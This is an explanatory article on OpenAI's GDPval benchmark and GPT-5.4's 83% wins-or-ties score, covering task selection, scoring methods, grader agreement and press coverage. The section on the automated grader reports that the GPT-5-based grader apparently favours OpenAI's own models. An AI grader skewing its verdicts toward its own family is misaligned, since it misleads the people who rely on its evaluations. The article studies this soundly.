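# GPT-5.4's 83% score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional knowledge work

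## What did OpenAI report about GPT-5.4?

GPT-5.4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and produce documents. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 5 March 2026 and presented it mainly as a tool for office work, calling it "our most capable and efficient frontier model for professional work". In the announcement, OpenAI listed first among its results a score of 83.0% on GDPval, its own test of how well a model does the written and computer-based work of accountants, lawyers, nurses, engineers and other professionals.

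Paying subscribers got the model in ChatGPT as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking. ("Thinking" means the model works through a problem at some length before it answers.) Developers could use it through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model, and through Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming and other multi-step computer work. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4 Pro for the most complex tasks and charged developers twelve times as much for it.

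According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 combined the programming skill of an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with better handling of spreadsheets, presentations and documents. It could also operate a computer directly, reading screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. On OpenAI's internal test of spreadsheet models that a junior investment banking analyst might build, GPT-5.4 averaged 87.3%, against 68.4% for GPT-5.2. In 68.0% of comparisons, human raters preferred its presentations to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on FinanceAgent v1.1, another test of professional work, with 56.0% against 59.5%.

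### How GDPval produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. In many benchmarks, each question has a correct answer, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. Office work seldom has a single correct answer. For example, two competent lawyers will write different briefs from the same file, and both may be good.

OpenAI addressed this problem by scoring models' work against professionals' work. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, September 2025) introduced GDPval, named after gross domestic product because its tasks come from occupations in the industries that contribute most to the US economy. It has 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Each task asks for a deliverable, a finished work product such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief, a slide deck or a nursing care plan. An experienced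 professional writes the task and produces a deliverable for it. The model then makes its own from the same instructions and reference files. In each comparison, an expert grader from the same occupation looks at both deliverables without knowing which is the model's, and decides whether the model's is better than the professional's, as good as it, or worse.

The headline measure, "wins or ties", is the share of comparisons in which the grader found the model's deliverable better or as good:

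wins or ties = (wins + ties) ÷ (wins + ties + losses)

Suppose graders make ten comparisons. They prefer the model's deliverable in five, find the two equally good in three, and prefer the professional's in two. The score counts both wins and ties, so the model scores 80%, even though graders prefer its deliverable in only 50% of the comparisons.

### The figures

OpenAI described GPT-5.4 as "matching or exceeding industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons" on GDPval. Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss, so GPT-5.4 lost the other 17.0%. The announcement also gave GDPval scores for four other OpenAI models.

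| Model | Wins or ties | Losses to the professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 29.1% |

Graders still preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.4's in about one comparison out of six. The score doesn't measure how bad those losses were. A clumsy layout and a serious accounting error each count as one loss if they lead the grader to prefer the professional's work.

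The more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro scored one point lower than the standard GPT-5.4, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro had scored about three points higher than GPT-5.2. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at the slightly lower "heavy" setting. Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The difference in settings matters more for the size of the gain over GPT-5.2 than for the 83.0% score itself.

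### Three ways to misread 83%

The 83% is a percentage of comparisons, not tasks, and a single task can have several comparisons if more than one grader judges it. Suppose there are two tasks with three graders each, which makes six comparisons. On one task, all three graders prefer the model's deliverable. On the other, two prefer the model's and one prefers the professional's. The model has won five of the six comparisons, or 83%, but it has succeeded on 100% of the tasks if success takes a majority of graders, and on 50% if it takes all of them. Both definitions are defensible. OpenAI has not always distinguished comparisons from tasks. When it introduced GDPval, it wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had equalled or surpassed humans "in just under half the tasks".

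The 83.0% includes ties as well as wins, and OpenAI's results table doesn't show how much of it is ties, so it is wrong to say that GPT-5.4 beats professionals 83% of the time. A model with eight wins and two losses would score 80%, and so would a model with one win, seven ties and two losses, although only the first usually did better than the professional.

Counting ties as successes also means that a model can score above 50% without being better than the professionals. For example, a model that wins three comparisons, ties four and loses three is level with the professionals but scores 70%, as they would if scored the same way. To be better, it has to win more comparisons than it loses. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, so it lost 17.0% of comparisons. It was ahead of the professionals on balance if it clearly won more than 17.0%, which would be the case if ties made up less than 66%.

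GDPval has no data on what share of jobs or working hours AI could automate, and reading the 83% score as either is the misreading with the largest consequences. Registered nurses are on OpenAI's list of occupations, and a model can draft a care plan, but the test doesn't cover bedside work. Even the desk work is limited to tasks in which the model gets a clear prompt, the necessary files and one attempt. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that a lawyer may first have to talk to the client and work out whether a brief is the right thing to write. It also acknowledged that the test leaves out revision after feedback, and that most jobs are more than a list of tasks.

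A model's score can be very different from the share of working hours it affects. If a lawyer works forty hours a week and spends ten of them drafting documents from complete instructions, a model that won every comparison on such documents would score 100% but affect only ten of the forty hours. It would not free all ten, because somebody has to prepare the instructions and check the draft. Checking is harder to skip with a model that loses one comparison in six, because nobody knows in advance which drafts are bad.

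### How the press reported the score

Journalists mostly reported the number correctly, and the problems were in how they described it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026), published on the day of the release, kept OpenAI's wording, "83% of comparisons". It warned readers that OpenAI had produced the figures itself. It also objected that OpenAI had compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 rather than the more recent GPT-5.3. This objection matters little for GDPval, because OpenAI's table included GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 70.9%, the same as GPT-5.2.

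The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* reported that the model "scores 83.0 percent, meeting or exceeding industry professionals", but did not explain what it was a percentage of. According to a heading in the same article, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals "across 44 occupations", which a reader could easily take to mean in each of the 44. The overall score cannot support that reading, because a model can average 83.0% while doing much better in some occupations than in others.

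The caption under The Decoder's chart broke GPT-5.4's result down into 70.8% wins and 69.2% ties. These can't both be right, because they add up to 140%, so neither is safe to use. The caption also described a dashed line at 50% as the baseline for human experts. As explained above, 50% is a poor marker of equality on a scale that counts every tie as a success.

The looser style of reporting predates GPT-5.4. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that GPT-5.2 had met or exceeded human experts on difficult professional tasks "70.9% of the time". The figure was a share of graders' judgements about the tasks in one test, but the phrase suggests how often a user could count on the model at work, or even a share of working time.

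### Where the score stands now

The 83.0% was OpenAI's best GDPval result for seven weeks. On 23 April 2026, the company released its next model, GPT‑5.5, and reported 84.9% wins or ties for it (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026).

After that, the measure did not appear in two major launches. In July, the tables in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) had no wins-or-ties score. They instead had results from GDPval-AA, a separate evaluation by the firm Artificial Analysis that uses GDPval's public tasks. Those results are Elo ratings, a points system used in chess, so they can't be compared with the percentage of times a model wins or ties against professionals. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had no GDPval score either, although it had a section on "a step change in professional work" and a table of professional benchmarks.

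TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called GDPval "notably absent" from the launch. The article presented the omission as odd because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was describing the model as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. GDPval is the company's own test of such work. The omission isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra did badly on the test, but it leaves readers without a score to compare with GPT-5.4's 83.0%.

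OpenAI has continued to use GDPval. Its economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar used it in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, to examine whether business departments made more use of OpenAI's most capable models where those models had improved most on the test. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments between GPT-5.6's GDPval gains and the growth in use. This is a modest correlation. In a linear fit, differences in GDPval gains would account for about 12% of the variation between departments. OpenAI therefore had GDPval results for GPT-5.6, even though it left the wins-or-ties score out of that model's launch tables.

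GPT-5.4 is no longer one of OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it also advertised for professional work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

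## Which jobs and tasks does GDPval cover?

GPT-5.4's 83.0% is an average over the tasks in GDPval, so it applies only to the kinds of work OpenAI included in the test. *GDPval*, a paper by Patwardhan, Dias and other OpenAI researchers that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes how they chose that work. They picked sectors of the US economy, then occupations within each sector, and then hired people from those occupations to write the tasks.

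### From sectors to occupations

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together, these sectors produced about 76% of GDP. The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, then chose the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Retail trade has only four, probably because no fifth occupation was predominantly digital.

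| Sector | Share of GDP | Occupations in GDPval | Their combined yearly wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | Property managers; counter and rental clerks; real estate sales agents; real estate brokers; concierges | $62 billion |
| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers; administrative services managers; child, family and school social workers; police supervisors; recreation workers | $118 billion |
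| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Production supervisors; buyers and purchasing agents; shipping and inventory clerks; industrial engineers; mechanical engineers | $199 billion |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers; lawyers; accountants and auditors; computer and information systems managers; project management specialists | $741 billion |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | Registered nurses; supervisors of office staff; medical and health services managers; nurse practitioners; medical secretaries | $586 billion |
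| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers; customer service representatives; financial services sales agents; personal financial advisers; financial analysts | $407 billion |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers; supervisors of retail sales workers; pharmacists; private detectives | $583 billion |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | Sales representatives for technical products; sales representatives for other products; sales managers; supervisors of non-retail sales workers; order clerks | $259 billion |
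| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors; editors; journalists; audio and video technicians; film and video editors | $36 billion |

Each occupation could go in only one sector, so some placements look odd. Private detectives are in retail, and supervisors of office staff are in health care. The one-sector rule also narrows the test, because OpenAI wanted experts with experience in both the occupation and its assigned sector. The customer service tasks, for example, come from people who worked in finance, although every industry has customer service staff.

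Because GDPval takes five occupations from each sector, it also includes some small ones. Concierges are included, with total wages of $1.8 billion a year. In professional services, the fifth-ranked occupation was project management specialists, with $109 billion, so an occupation in that sector with fifty times the concierges' total wages would have been left out.

The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Each has roughly the same number of tasks, with at least 30 in the full set and exactly five in the gold subset, the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. General and operations managers earn 16% of the wages but account for 2% of the gold tasks, while the five information occupations earn about 1% and account for 11%. OpenAI's headline score is an unweighted share of comparisons, so film editors' tasks affect it as much as software developers' tasks do. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali,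 Saad-Falcon et al., 2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, instead weights the gold tasks by sector GDP and employment before averaging them.

### What "digital" means

To decide which occupations were predominantly digital, the researchers used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They gave these tasks one by one to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and told it to answer 1 if the task was mainly digital or knowledge work and 0 if it was mainly manual or physical. They then weighted each task by its O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance:

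digital score = total weight of the digital tasks ÷ total weight of all the occupation's tasks

An occupation needed a score of at least 60%. OpenAI described this threshold as a starting point, meant to focus the test on occupations where AI could raise productivity the most.

The paper uses counter and rental clerks as its worked example. O*NET lists 16 tasks for them, each weighted between 5% and 7%. GPT-4o classified ten as digital, including keeping records of transactions, explaining rental fees and answering the telephone. It classified six as physical, such as inspecting rental items and preparing merchandise for display. The ten digital tasks add up to 63.9%, above the 60% cutoff, so the clerks qualified. If GPT-4o had classified any one of the ten as physical, the occupation would have been excluded. Some of its choices are hard to defend. It counted advising customers on the care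 of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers to discuss what they wanted to rent as physical.

GDPval uses "digital" to mean something close to "not physical", which is much broader than "done on a computer". Ten of the 44 occupations, including software developers and lawyers, were rated 100% digital. Registered nurses were rated 81% digital, which would be hard to believe if the rating measured time at a screen. The lowest rating was 62.5%, for recreation workers.

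The researchers checked their digital scores against a framework that the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor published in 2011, which rates occupations on analytical, interpersonal, routine and manual work. Occupations with high digital scores had more non-routine mental work and less manual work, which supports the line between mental and manual work. However, the framework's category of non-routine mental work includes dealing with people, so the check can't distinguish a job spent writing documents from one spent talking to customers.

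### Who wrote the tasks, and who checked them

OpenAI recruited professionals through LinkedIn and direct approaches. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, fluent English and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted about 10% of applicants, including at least five from each occupation. Those it accepted had 14 years of experience on average, came mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and earned at least $40 an hour on the project. OpenAI also looked for variety within occupations, for example by hiring lawyers from different practice areas and firms of different sizes.

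These people are successful by the standards of their occupations, so a model that matches them has matched better-than-average workers. The tasks may also lean towards work that senior people do or remember doing.

Before writing for the real test, each expert wrote a practice task and revised it until an experienced reviewer approved it. OpenAI's models then screened every submission and flagged tasks that didn't belong to the occupation, didn't happen mainly on a computer, lacked files or looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes. The experts decided how to respond to the flags.

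Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A general reviewer checked that it met the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was typical of the job and whether someone else in that occupation could complete it from the material supplied. A third reviewer worked with the writer on revisions until the task met OpenAI's standard. The second review had the most effect on what GDPval covers. A fair comparison requires tasks that an outsider can complete, but this requirement excludes work that depends on knowing a particular firm, client or history.

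### One task in full

The poster for *GDPval* reproduces a complete task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. In the prompt, the concierge team manages reservations for the "hale club", a secondary membership for new or prospective members, who can stay on the property before or while they buy or build a home there.

The task is to write a standard operating procedure, or step-by-step guide, for making these reservations. The guide has to cover every step, tool and system involved and include screenshots. It also has to be easy to follow, carry professional branding and work in print and on screen. It is meant to be the concierge team's official reference, so that everyone enters reservations accurately and in the same way.

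The prompt comes with two Word documents, one containing detailed instructions for making a reservation and the other containing the screenshots. The deliverable is a single PDF.

This is realistic work, and many offices need such guides, but somebody had already done much of it. The instructions document explains how to make a reservation, so the model only has to organise that information, match the screenshots to the steps, write clearly and lay out the pages. It sees the club's reservation system only in the screenshots. It doesn't ask a colleague which steps people get wrong or deal with a guest whose house is three months late.

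Zeinali and colleagues mention other similar gold tasks, including preparing a travel itinerary, planning a factory schedule to clear a backlog, and turning notes from a retail investigation into a report. About two-thirds of the gold tasks come with at least one reference file, and the rest have only the prompt.

### How long the tasks take and what they are worth

Patwardhan and colleagues published summary statistics for both sets of tasks.

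| | Gold subset (220 tasks) | Full set (1,320 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 9.49 hours | 8.63 hours |
| Median time | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Longest task | 100 hours | 605 hours |
| Mean value | $398 | $391 |
| Median value | $175 | $147 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few tasks are very long. The 605-hour task alone, about fifteen weeks of full-time work, adds almost half an hour to the mean of the full set. Half of the gold tasks take five hours or less. The commonly quoted value of about $400 of labour per task is also a mean raised by a few large tasks, and more than three-quarters of the gold tasks are worth less.

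Elsewhere, the paper gives a lower average time, with 7 hours in the introduction and 404 minutes for the gold subset in the cost analysis. These are almost certainly the same number, since 404 minutes is 6.7 hours. The mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks is about 40% higher, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI used two sets of estimates. For the cost analysis, it used the time that each task's writer reported, after reviewers from the occupation had corrected errors. It also asked occupational experts to rate how long each task would take, and the 9.49 hours, which the table labels as an average time, may come from those ratings. The dollar figures fit this explanation. The ICLR paper defines a task's value as the writer's time estimate multiplied by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The mean value of $398 is only 10%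 above the $361 in the cost analysis, so the two are probably based on similar times. This isn't certain, because the earlier version of the paper, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), gave the same dollar figures but described them as the wage multiplied by the average estimated time.

All of these times are people's estimates, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may have guessed too high or too low. Zeinali and colleagues published a separate set of expert times for the same 220 tasks, from the data company Snorkel AI, with a median of 2.34 hours, less than half of OpenAI's five. OpenAI's figure may be higher because its task writers were thinking of the original job, including the time they spent gathering material that the prompt now supplies. A typical GDPval task may involve only two or three hours of work, so estimates of savings that start from seven or nine hours may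 be too high.

### How much of each job the tasks cover

O*NET describes work at several levels of detail, and GDPval's coverage differs greatly between two of them. The most general level consists of 41 work activities, such as analysing data, which occur in many occupations. A lower level lists specific tasks, such as computing what a customer owes for a rental.

| | In O*NET, as the paper counts it | In the gold subset | Coverage |
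|---|---|---|---|
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63% |
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14% |

OpenAI correctly claims that GDPval covers the majority of work activities, but these activities are very broad categories. A single task that involves analysing data counts as covering that activity, no matter how many other kinds of analysis the 44 occupations require.

The 14% figure is a share of 1,470 tasks, but O*NET has 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations, according to *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares how people and AI systems carry out the same work. The 1,470 must be a subset, presumably the tasks of GDPval's own occupations. If so, the gold subset covers about five of the 33 tasks in an average GDPval occupation, and about 1% of all O*NET tasks.

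Some of this gap is simply a matter of size, because five test tasks can't cover 33 job tasks. The full set has six times as many and must cover more, though the paper has coverage figures only for the gold subset. More tasks of the same type would not close the gap, however, because OpenAI left several kinds of work out on purpose:

- manual and physical work
- work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, meaning things people know from experience but would struggle to write down
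- work that needs access to personal information
- work in proprietary software
- communication between individuals.

The full instructions in the prompts also make the tasks easier, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them.

GDPval excludes live conversation, but OpenAI counted tasks that rely on it as digital when choosing the occupations. Counter and rental clerks qualified because 63.9% of their weighted tasks counted as digital. Six of those ten tasks, which make up 38.6% of the job, consist mainly of dealing with customers: taking orders, explaining fees, describing items, advising on their care, answering the telephone and recommending products. The other four, which make up 25.3%, involve calculating charges, filling in forms, keeping records and making reservations. GDPval can include written customer contact, such as a reply to a complaint. On this reading, only about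 a quarter of the clerks' work is in a form that GDPval tests directly. The share will be much higher for editors or accountants.

No other benchmark studied in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) covered more work activities or job families than GDPval. The researchers used a language model to match the tasks in 43 benchmarks to O*NET, and two human annotators agreed with a sample of its matches about 90% of the time. GDPval's public tasks covered 24 of the 41 work activities, close to OpenAI's own count of 26, and 11 of the 23 broad job families. Interpersonal work, which is part of most jobs, was largely absent from the benchmarks studied.

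### In what sense the tasks are representative

Patwardhan and colleagues have reasons to call GDPval's tasks representative. They used GDP and wages to decide what to cover, whereas many benchmarks cover whatever is easy to score, such as programming problems. The tasks come from work that professionals had done. When OpenAI asked experts to rate how representative each gold task was of their occupation, the average was 4.5 out of 5. A retail executive with 15 years of experience said the tasks "mirrored the work I performed regularly", and other professionals said similar things.

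These ratings are good evidence that the individual tasks are realistic, but not that the tasks together resemble a job, because each rating covers only one task. Five documents that a concierge might write could all score 5 out of 5, even if concierges spend most of their day with guests. The raters also weren't fully independent, since OpenAI drew most of its reviewers from the people who wrote the tasks.

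The researchers used O*NET's task lists to spread the test over different parts of each job. This makes the tasks varied, but it doesn't make them statistically representative, which would require including each kind of work in proportion to the time people spend on it. O*NET's frequency ratings would have allowed a rough estimate of those proportions. The researchers used the ratings to decide which occupations to include, but they don't describe using them to decide how many tasks of each kind to collect.

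The researchers accept much of this. They call the dataset "a limited, initial cut of knowledge work tasks" and attribute its gaps in industries and occupations to their budget. They also made their description of it more precise, changing "real-world economically valuable tasks" in the 2025 abstract to "knowledge-work tasks" in the published one (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark more carefully still, as covering "well-specified tasks drawn from selected real-world occupations". GPT-5.4's 83.0% score applies to tasks of that kind, and each of the 44 occupations counts about equally toward it.

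## How do graders decide that a model matched a professional?

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited additional experts from each occupation to grade GDPval. They held graders to the same experience requirement as task writers and screened the graders with a questionnaire about the occupation. Graders see the request, the reference files and the two unlabelled deliverables, and explain each choice in writing.

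This is slow work. A comparison took over an hour on average, and graders needed 109 minutes when they met a task for the first time. In the paper, each model made three attempts at every gold task and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task:

3 attempts × 3 graders × 220 tasks = 1,980 comparisons per model

At an hour or more each, grading a single model takes about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year.

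OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) attributes that model's GDPval result to "expert human judges", but the GDPval passage in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* doesn't identify the graders or give the number of comparisons. Experts probably graded GPT-5.4 too, because OpenAI said in 2025 that its automated grader was not yet reliable enough to replace them. It is unknown whether each task again got nine comparisons.

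### What graders reward

Graders have no answer key. OpenAI says that task writers produced detailed scoring rubrics to make grading more consistent, but the paper mentions the rubrics only as material for the automated grader, so it is unclear how much the human graders relied on them. Besides correctness, graders often considered structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance, so a deliverable with the right numbers can lose to one that is easier to read.

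One experiment suggests that presentation affects graders' decisions. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it to turn every page of its work into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix what it found. Its win rate rose by five percentage points. They also improved the scaffold, the software around the model, so better layout may not explain the whole gain.

The researchers used a language model to sort the graders' written reasons into types of failure. By this sorting, graders of GPT-5's work cited factual errors in 2.2% of all samples, formatting problems or unusable files in 5.9%, and missing content or other failures to follow instructions in 10.0%. These add up to only 18%, but GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. In many of the other losses, the grader may just have found the professional's work better. The sorting is also somewhat uncertain.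 Patwardhan and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that GPT-5's losses were concentrated in formatting, but in the paper's figures, missed instructions are more common.

The low rate of factual errors is reassuring only if graders would have noticed such errors. Even on a first reading, graders spent about a quarter of the time that the professionals said the task required. That is enough time to notice a missing section, but often not enough to rebuild a financial model and find a wrong cell. Graders can also miss a professional's mistakes, so missed errors could raise or lower the model's score.

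### Three ways to count a tie

OpenAI has used three methods to turn graders' verdicts into a percentage, and listed all three for GPT-5.2: "wins or ties", "clear wins" and "no ties". "Clear wins" is the share of all comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's deliverable. OpenAI didn't define "no ties".

In an invented set of 100 judgements, the model wins 43, ties 40 and loses 17. The table includes two plausible readings of "no ties".

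| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | (43 + 40) ÷ 100 | 83% |
| Clear wins | 43 ÷ 100 | 43% |
| "No ties", leaving the ties out | 43 ÷ (43 + 17) | 72% |
| "No ties", counting each tie as half a win | (43 + 20) ÷ 100 | 63% |

The same judgements produce scores 40 points apart, depending on the scoring method. The share of wins or ties measures how often a model's work was at least as good as the professional's. Counting only clear wins is too strict for that purpose, because it treats equally good work as a failure. The last method is the most useful for finding out whether the model or the professional did better overall, because two equally good competitors would each score 50%.

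OpenAI may instead have obtained its "no ties" figures by making graders pick a winner. It labelled the other two measures "ties allowed", which suggests that graders couldn't declare a tie for the "no ties" measure. GPT-5.2's "no ties" score is less than a point higher than it would be if its ties were split evenly, and about two points lower than if they were left out. Graders forced to choose would produce that pattern if they split the close calls almost equally between the model and the professional.

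Epoch AI's default GDPval chart shows the win rate, with wins plus ties as an option. A website that counts ties can therefore give a very different number for the same model, even though both numbers are correct.

A grader who can't decide between two long documents after an hour may reasonably call it a tie. The 83% score counts that tie as a success for the model, even though the grader may only have missed the difference.

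### How often graders agree

If two experts often disagree about the same pair of deliverables, a single verdict is weak evidence of which one is better. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number, H: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's. For two graders of the same sample:

agreement = mean of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

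A pair of graders scores 1 for agreement if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. For example, if two of three graders prefer the model's deliverable and the third calls a tie, the three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so agreement on that deliverable is 67%. The researchers averaged the scores over the pairs for each sample, and then over the samples.

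Human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often graders would agree by chance. Suppose two graders never opened the files, and each picked the model at random in 83% of comparisons and the professional in the other 17%, with no ties. They would both pick the model in 0.83² of cases and both pick the professional in 0.17², so they would agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's real experts did.

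The experts' 70.8% comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, which won much less often. The next table repeats the calculation with win rates from the paper, again ignoring ties.

| Model's win rate | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 78% |
| 29.1% (o4-mini) | 59% |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 52% |
| 83% (invented case) | 72% |

For a model like GPT-5, 71% agreement would be well above chance and would show that graders share a standard to a moderate degree. The same rate would be below chance for GPT-4o, because graders agree more often by chance when one side nearly always wins. This partly explains why Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models. They attributed the pattern to weaker models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, which is also plausible.

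Ties also change the level of agreement expected by chance. In the invented set with 43 wins, 40 ties and 17 losses, graders choosing at random in those proportions would reach about 61% agreement by OpenAI's formula. Readers would therefore need GPT-5.4's tie rate to interpret an agreement figure for it, and they can't use the 2025 figure instead.

Statisticians usually correct for chance agreement with measures such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers considered these less directly applicable because GDPval's scores are ordered, with a tie between a loss and a win. That isn't a strong reason, since both measures have versions for ordered scores.

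Disagreement between graders doesn't by itself mean that 83% is too high. If graders sometimes choose a winner at random, their errors pull the score towards 50%, so a model with a high score would look slightly worse than it is. Averaging many verdicts reduces the effect of individual quirks, but not of preferences that graders share. If most graders overvalue attractive slides, they will agree with each other and still overrate a model that makes attractive slides.

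### The automated grader

Expert grading is expensive, so OpenAI built an automated grader based on GPT-5 and opened it to outside researchers. The grader receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric, then picks the better deliverable. An expert trained in rubric writing drafts each rubric, and another expert from the occupation reviews it.

The automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, by the same formula. Patwardhan and colleagues emphasised that this is only five points below the agreement between humans. But if chance agreement is above 50%, those five points are a large part of the gap between guessing and human-level agreement. The comparison also leaves out 12 tasks, out of 220 in the gold set, that the automated grader often couldn't handle. Some required internet access, and three required running code in languages other than Python.

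More seriously, the automated grader agreed less with experts when it judged the more capable OpenAI models. The researchers connected this to earlier evidence that language models often favour their own answers (self-preference). Close contests could also lower agreement, because they are hard for any grader. However, the grader came closest to human levels of agreement on models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer at the time. Self-preference fits that result better than difficulty alone.

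For Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contributors ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort on the gold tasks and sent the results to OpenAI's automated grader. The average score was 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points, whereas OpenAI's leaderboard listed 34.6% wins or ties for the same model and setting. The grader could have been too generous to GPT-5, but the contributors also gave the model different tools from OpenAI's, which may have improved its work.

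An automated grader biased toward OpenAI's models would be unreliable for grading GPT-5.4. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading, and offer the automated grader only as a cheaper approximation.

### Could graders tell which work was the model's?

Graders saw the work without labels, but they could sometimes have guessed its source. The researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style or content, because then they would have been testing something other than the model's own work. They acknowledge that this left clues. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

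Graders could probably recognise a model's work even more easily from formatting faults. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares, which few professionals would leave in a finished document. Telling GPT-5 to inspect its pages removed the squares completely, so newer models may be harder to recognise from such faults.

Repetition might also help graders identify the professional's work, though the researchers don't mention this in their note on blinding. They calculated the 109-minute review time from the first time each expert graded a given task, which implies that some experts graded the same task more than once. Every comparison on a task uses the same professional's deliverable, so an expert who saw the same document again, paired with a different one, could work out that the professional had made it.

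It is hard to know how much graders' verdicts were affected by their guesses about which work came from the model. A grader who distrusts AI might mark down work that looks machine-made, while another might be impressed by it. OpenAI could have asked graders after each comparison which deliverable they thought came from the model, then checked whether those who guessed correctly gave different verdicts. The paper has no such results. The researchers say they kept the comparisons as blind as they could, but that experts may still have inferred where the work came from.

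### One professional's work as the standard

The model makes three attempts at each task, all of which count, but the task writer supplies only one deliverable. If that deliverable is unusually weak, all nine comparisons are easier for the model. Adding graders would not solve this problem, because they would compare the model's work with the same document.

A second professional's attempt at each task would help readers interpret the 83% score. If graders found the second professional's work as good as or better than the task writer's in 60% of comparisons, for example, then an ordinary competent colleague would score 60%. Without such a figure, readers know how GPT-5.4 did against the task writers but not how another accountant or nurse would have done.

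The baseline is also one person's work, whereas firms often have a colleague or manager check a document before it reaches a client. Patwardhan and colleagues note that such review "would commonly occur for tasks in GDPval", and that their cost estimates leave out the time it takes. Their reviewers checked the tasks, but the researchers don't describe a supervisor correcting the deliverables. A model that matches a professional working alone may therefore still fall short of what a good firm would send out.

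The professionals who wrote the tasks had an advantage because they drew on work from their own careers, so they knew the background and had chosen the problem. But their work may have suffered because they were producing it for a test, with no client to keep, and because OpenAI occasionally paid bonuses to increase output, subject to quality checks. Nobody has measured the net effect.

The researchers suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models once human work no longer provides a challenge. The test would remain useful for ranking models, but the score would no longer show how they compare with people.

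### What a loss means

The score counts every loss the same, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts from the same occupations to rate how bad the model's work was in a sample of GPT-5's losses.

| Verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the professional's was stronger | about 48% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, but not offensive or dangerous | about 26% |
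| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud | about 3% |
| Model better | The new grader disagreed with the original verdict | about 23% |

The paper gives figures for catastrophic work, bad and catastrophic work combined (29%), and disagreements. The other two shares come from subtraction.

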